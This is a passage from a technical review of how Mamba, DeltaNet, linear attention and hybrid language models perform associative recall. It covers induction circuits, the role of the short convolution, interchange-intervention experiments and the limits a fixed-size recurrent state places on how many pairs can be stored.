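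At each position the layer has access to the current token and the one before it, so a stored position and the query position can be compared in four ways. The circuit uses only the comparison between the previous token at the stored position and the current token at the query. In a simplified linear Mamba that Koren and colleagues trained on MQAR, only this comparison had weights that differed clearly from zero. The second net matrix likewise passed on only the current token of the stored position, which is the value. The trained model did not match the hand-built circuit exactly, since its non-zero blocks had more structure than a plain identity matrix. Koren and colleagues attribute this to selectivity between keys and values, which the hand-built circuit lacks.

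They also looked directly at the recurrent state. Its raw entries look random because each pair is spread over all of them. But when they projected both the key side and the value side back into the vocabulary, they got a table much like the one above, with high entries at the pairs in the prompt. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) had proved that one Mamba layer can solve MQAR with a different construction, in which every possible key has its own coordinate in the state. If the trained model had used that construction, projecting the value side would have been enough. The key side needed projecting as well because the keys also shared coordinates.

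A third check was to remove components from a one-layer Mamba and retrain it each time. The task had 16 pairs in sequences of 64 tokens, with a vocabulary of 128. Koren and colleagues removed the components cumulatively:

| Model | Accuracy, mean of five runs |
|---|---|
| One-layer Mamba without layer normalization | 100% |
| Also without decay | 100% |
| Also without the output gate | 100% |
| Also without the activation function after the convolution | 100% |
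| The same, with the convolution cut from four tokens to two | 100% |
| The same, with the convolution cut to one token | 6% |

A convolution of length one does not mix tokens. Accuracy drops to 6%, about one in 16, which is what guessing among the values in the prompt would give. The model still retains which values occurred, but not which key each belongs to.

By the last row, the layer has no decay, so its state is a sum of contributions from single tokens, regardless of their order. The prompts A 6 B 3 and A 3 B 6 therefore leave the same state, and no training could make the layer link a key to its value. The experiment shows that a convolution of length two is enough for recall, but not whether a complete Mamba, with its decay and selection gate, needs one.

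The weight analysis also covers only the linear model. For the full Mamba, Koren and colleagues rely on indirect evidence, mainly that its accuracy depends on width and state size in nearly the same way as the linear model's.

### Where two-layer models form the link

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues used a method that does not assume a particular circuit. They trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on associative recall with 32 pairs and a single query, dividing a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into keys and values. They varied the width from 16 to 256 and, for each architecture and width, kept the best result from a range of learning rates. They measured likelihood, the probability that a model assigned to the correct value.

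Softmax attention reached essentially 100% at every width from 32 up. Based, which alternates short convolution layers with linear attention layers, peaked at 98.9%. Mamba reached 90.3% at width 256 and DeltaNet 84.8%. Two older designs failed. Hyena, which relies on long convolutions, peaked at 29.9%, and H3, an early SSM, never reached 2%.

To find out how the successful models did it, Aryaman Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace one internal activation with the corresponding activation from another input. In the running example, suppose the original prompt is A 6 B 3 C 7 B and the corrupted one is A 6 D 3 C 7 B. The final B no longer matches an earlier key, so the model can't recover the value 3, and the likelihood of 3 collapses. The researchers then rerun the corrupted prompt, but at a single position they replace the second layer's input with the input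 from the original run. If the likelihood recovers, the missing information was at that position before the second layer ran.

Each position implies a different division of labour between the layers. Suppose first that the likelihood recovers when the researchers restore the value's position, where the token is 3. Then the first layer must have marked 3 with its key, as the previous-token head does in a transformer, and the second layer does the retrieval. If it recovers at the query, the final B, then the first layer has already linked the pair and fetched the answer. Aryaman Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval. Recovery at the original key means that the first layer has moved nothing useful, and the second layer does everything. At width 256 the likelihoods were:

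| Architecture | Original prompt | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Attention and Based store the link at the value and use it one layer later. The other three retrieve the value in the first layer, although among the best Mamba models at each width, the one at width 32 did so in the second. The two-layer division does not require softmax attention, since Based uses a convolution as the previous-token head and linear attention as the induction head.

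Interventions between layers suggest that Mamba does not perform induction, but they cannot show what happens inside a layer. Direct retrieval in a single layer could still consist of a linking step followed by a matching step. Aryaman Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolution did the linking, and retrained Mamba with different filter lengths. Increasing the length from one to two raised the likelihood from almost nothing to roughly its normal level. Mamba without the convolution also failed to learn the task. So did Based with long filters in place of its short ones, although a long filter also covers the previous token. A short convolution isn't enough by itself, as Hyena has one too.

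### The detour through the next key

The next interventions were on the output of the convolution inside Mamba's layers. Ten of the trained Mambas had learned the task to a noticeable degree. In one of them, the second layer's convolution carried information about the key to the value's position, as expected from the circuit of Koren and colleagues. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution carried it to the position of the next key. In the running example, restoring the convolution's output at the next key, C, rather than at the value, 3, brought back the answer to the query B.

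Mamba's convolution normally covers four tokens, so at C it covers 6, B, 3 and C. Both halves of the pair B–3 are still inside this window, and the layer can write them to its state one step later than in the hand-built circuit. Aryaman Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first ties the key to its value and then retrieves the value by matching the key. Under this report's definition, which ties each token to the one before it, the procedure is a close variant of induction. The convolution still does the linking and the state still does the matching, but the layer uses a wider window.

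The two accounts of Mamba are compatible. The models whose weights Koren and colleagues analysed had a convolution of length two, so the window at C contained only 3 and C, and the first layer could form the pair B–3 only at 3. With a filter of length four, the pair can form at either 3 or C. It isn't clear why training should favour C, but the choice seems to make little difference to what the model can do, since Mamba learned recall with filters of two, three and four tokens. In a pretrained Mamba, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* found that the convolutions of layer 39 also move names one position forward.

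The interventions show where information about the key travels, but not how the state represents it. Aryaman Arora and colleagues ran them only on Mamba, so they did not test whether DeltaNet's direct retrieval can be divided into the same two steps.

### Can Mamba do without the convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto came to the opposite conclusion about the convolution. In their MQAR experiments, a one-layer Mamba scored 99%, and 98% without the convolution. It also scored 98% without the output gate, and 98% when they rebuilt it like a transformer, with Mamba's recurrent component followed by a feed-forward layer. They inferred that the recurrence itself was the source of Mamba's recall. The two experiments differ in several respects:

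| | Aryaman Arora and colleagues | Okpekpe and Orvieto |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per sequence | 32 | 4 to 64 |
| Queries per sequence | 1 | one for each pair |
| Vocabulary | 8,192, keys and values separate | 8,192, keys and values shared |
| Model | two Mamba layers, no feed-forward layers | one layer, defined as a sequence mixer and a feed-forward layer |
| Widths tested | 16 to 256 | 64 to 2,048 |
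| Training | 100,032 sequences, 16 passes | 100,000 sequences, 50 passes |
| Mamba without the convolution | near zero | 98% |

Okpekpe and Orvieto do not give the width or the number of pairs behind the 98% score. They probably used 64 pairs, because the attention model in the same comparison scored 2%, about what guessing among 64 values would yield. If so, their task was the harder of the two. The shared vocabulary also made it harder. An easier task therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

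The amount of training might explain the difference in results. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained only on the answer to the single query in each sequence, or about 1.6 million answers over 16 passes. Okpekpe and Orvieto's models were trained on 320 million, about 200 times as many, with 64 queries per sequence and 50 passes. Even with four pairs, the ratio would be about 12. A Mamba without a convolution might be able to learn recall but need far more examples to do so. Okpekpe and Orvieto also showed that recurrent models succeed only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss. Aryaman Arora and colleagues did search over learning rates, so this could account for part of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

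Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution more directly, though their results are preliminary and not peer reviewed. They compared one-layer models that had width 32 and 1,024 entries of state, with and without a convolution of length four, and changed nothing else. The convolution has no recurrent state of its own here, so any gain comes from better use of the same memory. With 32 pairs and a shared learning rate, adding the convolution raised accuracy from 52% to 98% for a gated delta-rule layer and from 15% to 59% for a Mamba-2 layer.

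Boesch and Wee then tuned the learning rate of the models without a convolution. The delta-rule layer rose to 87%, against 99.9% for a tuned version with the convolution, but the Mamba-2 layer never got past 17%. Okpekpe and Orvieto's warning about learning rates therefore holds for the delta-rule layer, but tuning did not fix Mamba-2, the layer closest to theirs. The comparison is imperfect because Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trained less well than the official one (59% against 87% with the convolution and the same state size), and because Mamba-2 uses a simpler decay than the original Mamba.

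The convolution also reduced the differences between the layers. Boesch and Wee compared a layer with a delta-rule-style correction to the same layer without it. Without a convolution, the scores were 65% with the correction and 39% without it. Adding a convolution raised them to 99% and 96%. Comparing a Mamba with its convolution to another recurrent layer without one therefore partly measures the convolution's effect.

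The 39% and 87% scores also show that some linking is possible without a convolution. A model that used only the set of values in the prompt, without their pairings, would have scored about 7%. As a check, Boesch and Wee shuffled the pairings in the test sequences, and the models stopped giving the old answers, as expected if they were using the pairings.

Based on the equations, the link might come from the way later tokens change the weight on a stored one, as they do in most recurrent layers. When Mamba reads 3, its decay shrinks what it stored for B by an amount that depends on 3, so the state depends on the order of the tokens. But the later tokens C and 7 shrink the same entry too, and the model would have to separate their effects. The delta rule also makes the state depend on order, because each correction acts on whatever the state already contains. This explanation is only a possibility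 in principle. Okpekpe and Orvieto report the accuracy of their Mamba without a convolution but do not trace how it finds its answers.

Theory does not settle whether the convolution is indispensable either. Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer Mamba can solve MQAR without its output gate, and that the convolution and the gate are enough even if the recurrence does not depend on the input. These proofs show only that certain combinations suffice. One of their experiments illustrates how little information about order the recurrence captures by itself. They trained Mamba's recurrent component, without convolution or gate, to return the fifth token of a random sequence, and it succeeded 8% of the time. When the input also encoded each token's position, it succeeded every time. That model had only linear layers around the recurrence, whereas Okpekpe and Orvieto's models had a feed-forward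 layer, which might help to decode weak information about order.

On balance, small Mamba models normally use the short convolution to link a key to its value, and they learn recall much more easily with it. They may not need it to learn recall, because one well-tuned set of experiments contradicts the claim that they do. A decisive test would apply interchange interventions to Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98% model.

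### Whether induction needs two layers

The usual argument that induction takes two attention layers assumes that attention is the only component that moves information between tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested what happens when it is not, by adding a convolution to different parts of a one-layer transformer:

| Where the convolution acts | Accuracy on MQAR |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2% |
| Queries, keys and values | 99% |
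| Keys only | 99% |
| Values only | 99% |
| Queries only | 2% |

The result for the keys is what the recall circuit predicts. The convolution adds information about B to the key of 3, so the query from the final B can match it. A convolution on the queries doesn't help because it only adds information about what preceded the final B, and 3 is still not linked to the B before it.

The result for the values is harder to explain. If the keys are unchanged, the final B matches the earlier B. A convolution over past tokens gives the earlier B the value of the token before it, which is 6, but the answer is the token after it. The model may have solved the task partly through the feed-forward layer, or the filter may also have covered the following token. Okpekpe and Orvieto report the effect but don't give a mechanism.

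Still, the result for the keys shows that induction needs two operations in a fixed order, but not two attention layers. The first creates the link that the second uses to find a match. Any component that gives a position access to its predecessor can perform the first, and in these models a two-token filter is enough.

Conversely, a second recurrent layer can replace the convolution in some conditions. Aryaman Arora and colleagues found this with a task called associative treecall. Instead of listing pairs, each prompt is a string generated by a grammar, a set of rules that expand a symbol into several others. The last symbol a rule produces counts as the parent of the rest, and the model is asked about one such relation. Since the other symbols may expand in turn, related tokens can be some distance apart. The researchers compare this with working out who ate the chicken from "John had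 chicken and Mary had pork". A model that always linked each token to the one before it would often link the wrong tokens.

Mamba matched or beat all the other architectures on this task at every width, and with its convolution it mostly used direct retrieval, as before. Without the convolution, it still scored 93.4% at width 256, slightly more than Based at 92.2%, but it used a different method. In the interventions, restoring the value's position now recovered most of the likelihood, so the first layer was linking the related tokens and the second was retrieving them. A two-layer transformer splits the task in the same way, but uses an attention head in each layer instead of a recurrent state.

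This makes it more puzzling that the same two-layer Mamba, also without a convolution, failed to learn the simpler link in ordinary recall. But the tasks differ in more than the tree structure. Associative treecall used 20 symbols instead of 8,192 and twice as many passes through the training data. Some of its pairings were also more likely than others, so models scored well above zero even with the key corrupted. A small vocabulary might make it much easier for a recurrent layer to learn which tokens belong together. Without a version of each task that uses the other's vocabulary, we can't tell which difference mattered. The result still shows that a recurrent state can form links as well as store them, and that a model can learn to do this from data.

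A second layer is also useful when a convolution already links keys to values. Koren and colleagues tested their simplified Mamba on prompts in which the same key occurred several times with different values, and the right answer was the most recent one. A one-layer model did no better than guessing among the values it had seen for that key, as expected from the circuit, because plain addition blends the values stored under one key. Models with more layers but the same total state size could solve the task. Koren and colleagues explain that the first layer can read out the value currently stored under the key, and the second can then add the difference between the new value and the old one, an update the delta rule performs in a single layer.

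## How many associations a fixed-size state can hold

When the keys in a recurrent layer overlap, retrieving one value also returns a little of every other stored value. This interference grows with the number of stored pairs, so a fixed-size state can hold only a limited number before a wrong value scores higher than the right one.

### How stored pairs interfere

Suppose that a layer has stored F pairs, each as the outer product of a key vector kₙ with N entries and a value vector vₙ with D entries. In the simplified Mamba of Koren and colleagues, N is the size of each channel's state vector and D is the width of the token embeddings. (Their layer also keeps a copy of each key next to its value, so the full state has 2ND entries, but the output ignores that half.) When the query equals the key kₘ, the layer reads out a blend of values. The model then scores every token p in the vocabulary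 by comparing its vector uₚ with the blend:

score(p) = Σₙ (kₙᵀkₘ)(vₙᵀuₚ)

Let all the vectors have length one. For the correct token, the term n = m is 1, and the other F − 1 terms are leakage. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.125 for 64. Each leaked term multiplies a key overlap by a value overlap, so its typical size is 1/√(ND), or about 0.03 for N = 16 and D = 64. The terms have different signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Its standard deviation is

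σ ≈ √(F / ND)

With 16 pairs, σ is 0.125, so the correct token's score of 1 is eight standard deviations above the average wrong score, compared with only four for 64 pairs.

Four standard deviations would be plenty against a single rival, but every other token in the vocabulary is a rival. The largest of V random scores is roughly σ√(2 ln V), which is 3.7σ for 1,024 tokens and 4.2σ for 8,192. The correct token usually wins if its score exceeds this, that is, if

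ND > 2F ln V

Koren and colleagues derive a law in which the product of the state and embedding dimensions must grow as the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Vocabulary size has a weak effect because an additional token causes an error only if it happens to score higher than all the others.

The law applies to typical prompts. In the worst case, all the leaked terms have the same sign, and their sum grows with F instead of √F. Guaranteeing correct recall on every prompt requires √(ND) to grow as F log V, so the state has to grow with the square of the number of pairs.

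### From the law to a recall probability

Koren and colleagues turn the same calculation into a formula for accuracy:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The extra N in the denominator adds 1/D to the variance of the scores to account for the overlap between the correct value and other tokens in the vocabulary. This overlap exists even if the state holds a single pair.

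The constant a measures how many stored links interfere for each fact. For a model with random, fixed embeddings, a is 2, because after the sequence A 6 B 3, the state contains the useless link from 6 to B as well as the two facts. Trained models place keys and values in perpendicular subspaces, which removes the interference from such links and reduces a to 1 for a single query. With many queries, a is about 5/4, because the random tokens between the queries also leave some key-value pairs in the state.

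For a single query (a = 1), the formula gives:

| Embedding D | State N | Pairs F | Vocabulary V | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 97% |
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 32% |
| 64 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 32 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 61% |
| 64 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 50,000 | 84% |

Halving both dimensions reduces accuracy from 97% to 32%. The third and fourth rows have the same product ND, but the one with the wider embedding is more accurate because widening the embedding also reduces the 1/D term. Doubling the number of pairs lowers accuracy slightly more than enlarging the vocabulary almost fiftyfold.

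To test the formula, Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models over a grid of dimensions and kept the best of several runs at each point, because they wanted to know whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. The linear model's accuracies fell close to the predicted curve. The full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape with the constant *a* about half as large, but they fitted this value to the results and did not derive it. In models with several layers, only the total state mattered. Accuracy on MQAR was about 38% whether one layer had N = 12, two had 6 each, three had 4 each, or four had 3 each.

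The growth with the number of pairs is more reliable than the exact percentages. The largest of 1,024 standard normal scores is typically about 3.2, whereas √(2 ln V) gives 3.7. Using 3.2 would raise the 32% in the table to around 50%. In tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000, accuracy also fell somewhat faster with vocabulary size than the formula implies.

### The limit for any recurrent model

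A cleverer encoding might avoid some of this circuit's interference, but any encoding needs a separate state for every list of values. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) applies this counting argument to copying a random string. With V possible tokens, there are Vⁿ strings of length n, but a state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ values. The model can therefore copy at most 2ᴮ strings correctly, so its accuracy is at most 2ᴮ/Vⁿ. Once the string contains more bits than the state, this limit halves with each additional bit. The paper also proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. The transformer finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies the token that followed them, much as an induction head does after matching a single token.

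In the paper's experiments, transformers also learned to copy from far fewer examples than Mamba. Among pretrained models, transformers were better at copying passages and at looking up numbers in a phone book. A transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion at lookup once the phone book was long enough. The theorem alone doesn't explain these results. The number of examples a model needs is a matter of training, and a phone book of a hundred entries contains only a few thousand bits, whereas the Mamba's state has millions of values.

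Simran Arora and colleagues had already connected recall with model size in *Zoology*, where they found that attention solved MQAR at the same width regardless of sequence length, while the gated convolutions needed more width for longer sequences. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), which introduced Based, Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues explained recall mainly by state size. They proved that the number of bits a recurrent model needs for MQAR grows in proportion to sequence length. They also found that recall improved across several architectures as the state grew, but larger states used more memory and slowed generation.

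Koren and colleagues extend the counting argument to models that make some mistakes. If the values come from half of the vocabulary and the model answers a share 1 − δ of queries correctly, the state must contain at least

(1 − δ) F log₂(V/2) − 1

bits. The lower bound therefore grows as F log V, at the same rate as the state that their circuit needs. No other design can improve on the circuit by more than a constant factor, as long as each entry has a fixed number of bits.

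But that factor can be very large. For 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and an accuracy of 97%, the bound is about 139 bits. The useful half of the state in the first row of the table has 1,024 entries, or 16,384 bits if each entry is a 16-bit number. The bound would permit a state more than a hundred times smaller, so finding out how many pairs a trained layer holds requires measurement.

### Measured capacity

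Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how many associations recurrent layers could hold with states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 entries. They trained each model on 100,000 sequences for 128 passes, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet correctly retrieved about one pair for every 32 entries of the state. For example, with a state of 1,024 entries, they retrieved about 32 of the 64 pairs in a prompt. Accuracy fell smoothly as pairs were added, as expected from interference. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ratio was one pair for every 36 entries.

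These numbers agree fairly well with the interference calculation. When F is much larger than N, Koren and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of one half at roughly 18 useful entries per pair for a single query and 23 for many. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models reached that accuracy at about 16. The formula also implies that the larger vocabulary should require 15% more entries per pair, and Lindqvist and Orvieto measured an increase of 12 or 13%.

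Other model properties mattered much less than state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto held state size fixed and varied the width of plain linear attention from 32 to 512, its parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million, and its number of heads from 1 to 16. They also tried keys up to four times as long as values, and values up to four times as long as keys. Most models still held about one pair per 32 state entries. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads and unequal key and value lengths. Layers with forget gates learned more slowly but gradually approached the same capacity.

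Copying gave almost the same number. The model read a random sequence drawn from 4,096 tokens and then had to reproduce it, given the correct previous token at every step. Lindqvist and Orvieto froze the state during reproduction so new writes could not disturb it. The layers predicted about one token correctly for every 30 entries, and the six types of layer were within about 6% of plain linear attention.

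The three measurements are even closer when expressed in bits. A value in the smaller MQAR vocabulary has 4,096 possibilities, or 12 bits, so 32 entries per pair works out to 0.38 bits per entry. The figure is 0.39 for the larger vocabulary and 0.40 for copying. A 16-bit number could in principle hold forty times as much, so the theorem of Jelassi and colleagues allows much longer copies than these layers achieved.

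Lindqvist and Orvieto also used the ratio to predict how many pairs a layer of their own language models, which have about 340 million parameters, could hold. They predicted roughly 3,600, which implies a state of about 130,000 entries. They then trained single layers of this size on recall, gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. They also tested copying on 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Plain linear attention predicted 3,743 tokens correctly, and DeltaNet predicted 3,701.

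A recurrent state uses its memory efficiently by this measure, because a softmax attention layer of width 1,024 would fill 130,000 entries after about 64 tokens, or 32 pairs.

Capacity in this sense is what a layer can learn to hold with ample training, and other experiments may fall short of it. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, trained gated linear attention on smaller recall tasks and recorded the smallest state dimension that gave 90% accuracy. The median dimension over five runs was 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs. Tripling the number of pairs from 8 to 24 therefore raised the median eightfold. But individual runs ranged from 16 to 64 for 16 pairs and from 32 to 128 for 24, so the result depended heavily on whether training reached a good solution. Plain linear attention did poorly on the two larger tasks at every state size Zhang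 tried, although it was one of the two best recurrent layers in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. That difference is more likely to come from training than from limited capacity.

### Better use of the same state

If a state has a fixed size, the remaining option is to write to it more carefully. The delta rule does so, but each of its corrections also disturbs older pairs. After an update with key kₜ, the value that the state returns for an older key k changes by

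βₜ(kₜᵀk)(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)

The change is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular or the new pair was already in the state. Otherwise, storing the new pair makes the layer recall earlier pairs less accurately.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiments show this tradeoff. At equal state size, layers with the delta rule retained about as many tokens in total as the other layers, but copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention, the ratio was 0.88. The delta rule therefore mainly changed which tokens the layers retained. It improved total recall most clearly at the largest scale of the MQAR test, where DeltaNet retrieved 14% more pairs than plain linear attention.

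Forgetting can reduce capacity when a task requires the model to keep everything. Kimi Delta Attention combines the delta rule with a separate forget gate for each channel of the key. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a large single layer of this kind to copy 4,096 tokens, it predicted only 1,988 correctly, far fewer than DeltaNet with the same state size. Training had not turned off the decay in many of its channels, so they kept erasing what they stored.

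Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, show that many of these updates solve variations of one problem, which is to fit the new pair while staying close to the old state. Plain linear attention chooses the state S that minimises

‖S − Sₜ₋₁‖² − 2⟨Sᵀkₜ, vₜ⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The second term rewards the read-out for pointing towards the new value, even if the state already returns that value. The delta rule replaces vₜ in this term with the scaled error βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ), so a pair changes nothing if the state already returns the correct value for its key. Gated DeltaNet-2, a more recent version, sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately.

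Shaj and colleagues' layer is based on the Kalman filter, a classical method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It tracks how certain each entry of the state is and changes uncertain entries more in response to new evidence. Tracking certainty requires a second table the same size as the state. They report that the layer matches or improves on other recurrent layers in tests that include associative recall. A better update could raise the fraction of a bit that each entry holds, but the number of entries still limits how much the state can hold.

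### Larger and differently shaped states

The direct way to increase capacity is to enlarge the state, but in ordinary linear attention, longer vectors or more heads also require larger projection matrices. Based avoids this by expanding its keys and queries with a fixed function. It turns a vector of 16 numbers into 273 features: all 256 products of two entries, the 16 original numbers, and a constant. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two expanded vectors is 1 + x + x²/2, where x is the original dot product. This approximates the exponential in softmax attention, so the expansion also sharpens the contrast between good and poor matches.

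Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, let the model learn the expansion. Each token produces a second, short key k′ with E entries, and the layer stores the outer product of both keys and the value. The state becomes a three-dimensional array, and a second query q′ helps to read it:

oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜᵀkᵢ)(q′ₜᵀk′ᵢ) vᵢ

An unwanted value is now retrieved with a weight equal to the product of its two keys' overlaps with the queries, so overlaps of 0.1 and 0.3 give it a weight of 0.03. A matrix with d-dimensional keys can hold d mutually perpendicular keys, while the three-dimensional state can hold d × E combinations of keys.

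In a small two-layer model without convolutions, gates or the delta rule, each doubling of E roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could store. With E = 16, it stored about 16 times as many pairs as ordinary linear attention, with only 1.08 times as many parameters outside the embeddings. The state was also 16 times as large, so each entry held no more than before. The second key enlarges the state with few extra parameters, but the model still has to store and update every entry.

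Sieberling and colleagues then trained language models with about 380 million parameters and compared several ways to enlarge the state of Gated DeltaNet. They kept the parameter count nearly equal, so a method that needs larger projections has to take parameters from elsewhere in the model. The conventional methods were larger heads, longer values and several values per key, as well as more heads for the doubled state. The recall column is the average accuracy on six tasks that require retrieval from the prompt:

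| Model | State | Perplexity on books, tokens 16,000–64,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 6.3 MB | 14.15 | 26.2% |
| Doubled, conventional methods | 12.6 MB | 14.12 to 14.28 | 26.6% to 27.5% |
| Doubled, second key | 12.6 MB | 13.95 | 28.4% |
| Quadrupled, conventional methods | 25.2 MB | 14.24 to 14.44 | 27.3% to 28.5% |
| Quadrupled, second key | 25.2 MB | 13.79 | 31.1% |
| Transformer | 12.6 MB per 1,000 tokens | 13.92 | 41.6% |

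Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The second key was the best method at both sizes. Without the delta rule, it did no better than the best conventional method for the doubled state (28.4% against 28.5%), but it was ahead for the quadrupled state.

The model with the quadrupled state predicted the later parts of books better than the transformer did, but it closed only about a third of the gap in recall. A shortage of entries seems unlikely to explain the rest of the gap, because each layer of the ordinary Gated DeltaNet already has about 130,000, enough for thousands of pairs by Lindqvist and Orvieto's measure.

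### What no fixed state can avoid

The counting limit applies to all these designs because it does not depend on how the model updates its state. More computation does not lift it either. Zhang makes this point about looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. If such a model carries only a fixed number of vectors from one round to the next, further rounds add computation but no memory. A transformer can write intermediate results into its output and look back at them later, but a recurrent model has to fit the tokens it generates into the same state as the prompt.

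The limit assumes that the values are random and that the query may concern any of them. Ordinary text is more predictable. Lindqvist and Orvieto's single layers copied it more accurately than random tokens, although the layers predicted text too poorly for guessing to explain the difference. A model also needs far less memory when a question comes before a document, because its state has to keep only what bears on the question. If the question comes afterwards, the model cannot recover anything its state has lost.

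## Retrieval circuits in pretrained recurrent and hybrid language models

The circuits and capacity limits described so far come mostly from small models trained only on recall. A model trained on text must learn retrieval alongside grammar and facts, and might learn it differently. Pretrained Mambas link neighbouring tokens with the short convolution, much as the small models do. When the relevant information spans a longer stretch of text, retrieval seems to take at least two layers, and recurrent layers do it less precisely than attention. In hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with some softmax attention layers, the attention layers do much of the retrieval.

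### An induction circuit with a delay

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, searched for an induction circuit in a Mamba with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. In their randomly generated test sequences, a pair A B occurred once, and A came back 8 to 128 tokens after its first appearance. If the model performs induction, the earlier pair should raise the logit of B after the second A. (A logit is the score that a model converts into a probability. A drop of 8 divides a token's odds by about 3,000.)

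To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a variant of the interchange intervention in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activations from a copy of the sequence with a different token in place of B. They began with each layer's recurrent state just before the second A, which contains everything the layer has retained from earlier text. Replacing the state of layer 17 (counting from zero) lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, between 0.7 and 2.0. Most other layers had little effect, though layer 12's reached about 2 at the two longest distances.

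They then traced how the pair got into the state of layer 17:

| Replaced activation in layer 17 | Position | Drop in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the convolution | A or B | at most 0.01 |
| Output of the convolution | the token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Input to the convolution, from a sequence with a different B | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to the convolution, from a sequence with a different A | A | 8.3 to 11.4 |

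At the input to layer 17, the information about a key and its value is still at their own positions. The layer's convolution combines the two at the token after the value, where the layer writes them to its state. In the running example A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the pair B–3 therefore enters the state at C. Aryaman Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in nine of their ten small Mambas, but in the hand-built circuit of Koren and colleagues, the pair enters one token earlier, at 3.

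Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This fairly describes the two-step procedure, since Mamba ties a token to its predecessor and later uses the link to predict. But a transformer needs heads in two successive layers to do this, while Mamba does it within one layer. The interventions also trace the pair only into the state, so they show that the later prediction depends on the stored pair but do not isolate the match between query and key.

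The same study used sparse autoencoders to compare what the two architectures represent. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. Wang and colleagues matched each feature of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text as Mamba, with the Mamba feature whose activity was most similar over a million tokens. The correlation averaged 0.74, against 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, so the result does not show that the two models also process longer patterns similarly.

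### The same delay in another task

The delay also occurs outside induction, in indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the one name that has not been repeated. After "Then, Anna, Ben and Carl went to the park. Anna and Carl gave a book to", the answer is Ben. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* examined a Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers that gets about 96% of such prompts right. Several kinds of ablation pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck.

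Names appeared in that layer's recurrent state one token late, shifted either by an earlier layer or by layer 39's own convolution. To find out which, the study replaced the convolution's input separately for each filter position. At the token after a name, the filter position that reads the previous token mattered, so layer 39's convolution makes the shift itself. In this model, the filter's weight for the token three places back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the filter covers only three tokens. That is still just enough for a pair such as B–3 to enter the state at C.

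The study also tested whether the stored names control the answer. It averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence one position after each name, over 50 to 100 prompts per name and position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the names in the second sentence, which repeat earlier ones. The convolution covers too few tokens to detect this repetition, so layer 39, which stores and retrieves the names, must depend on earlier layers to compare them.

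Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in their smaller Mamba. Neither group could explain it, and the convolution would let the layer write each token immediately. Training on the Pile is unlikely to be the cause, because Aryaman Arora and colleagues' small models learned the delay from random pairs. But all of these models use the original Mamba layer, so the delay could be specific to that design.

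### Similarity between states

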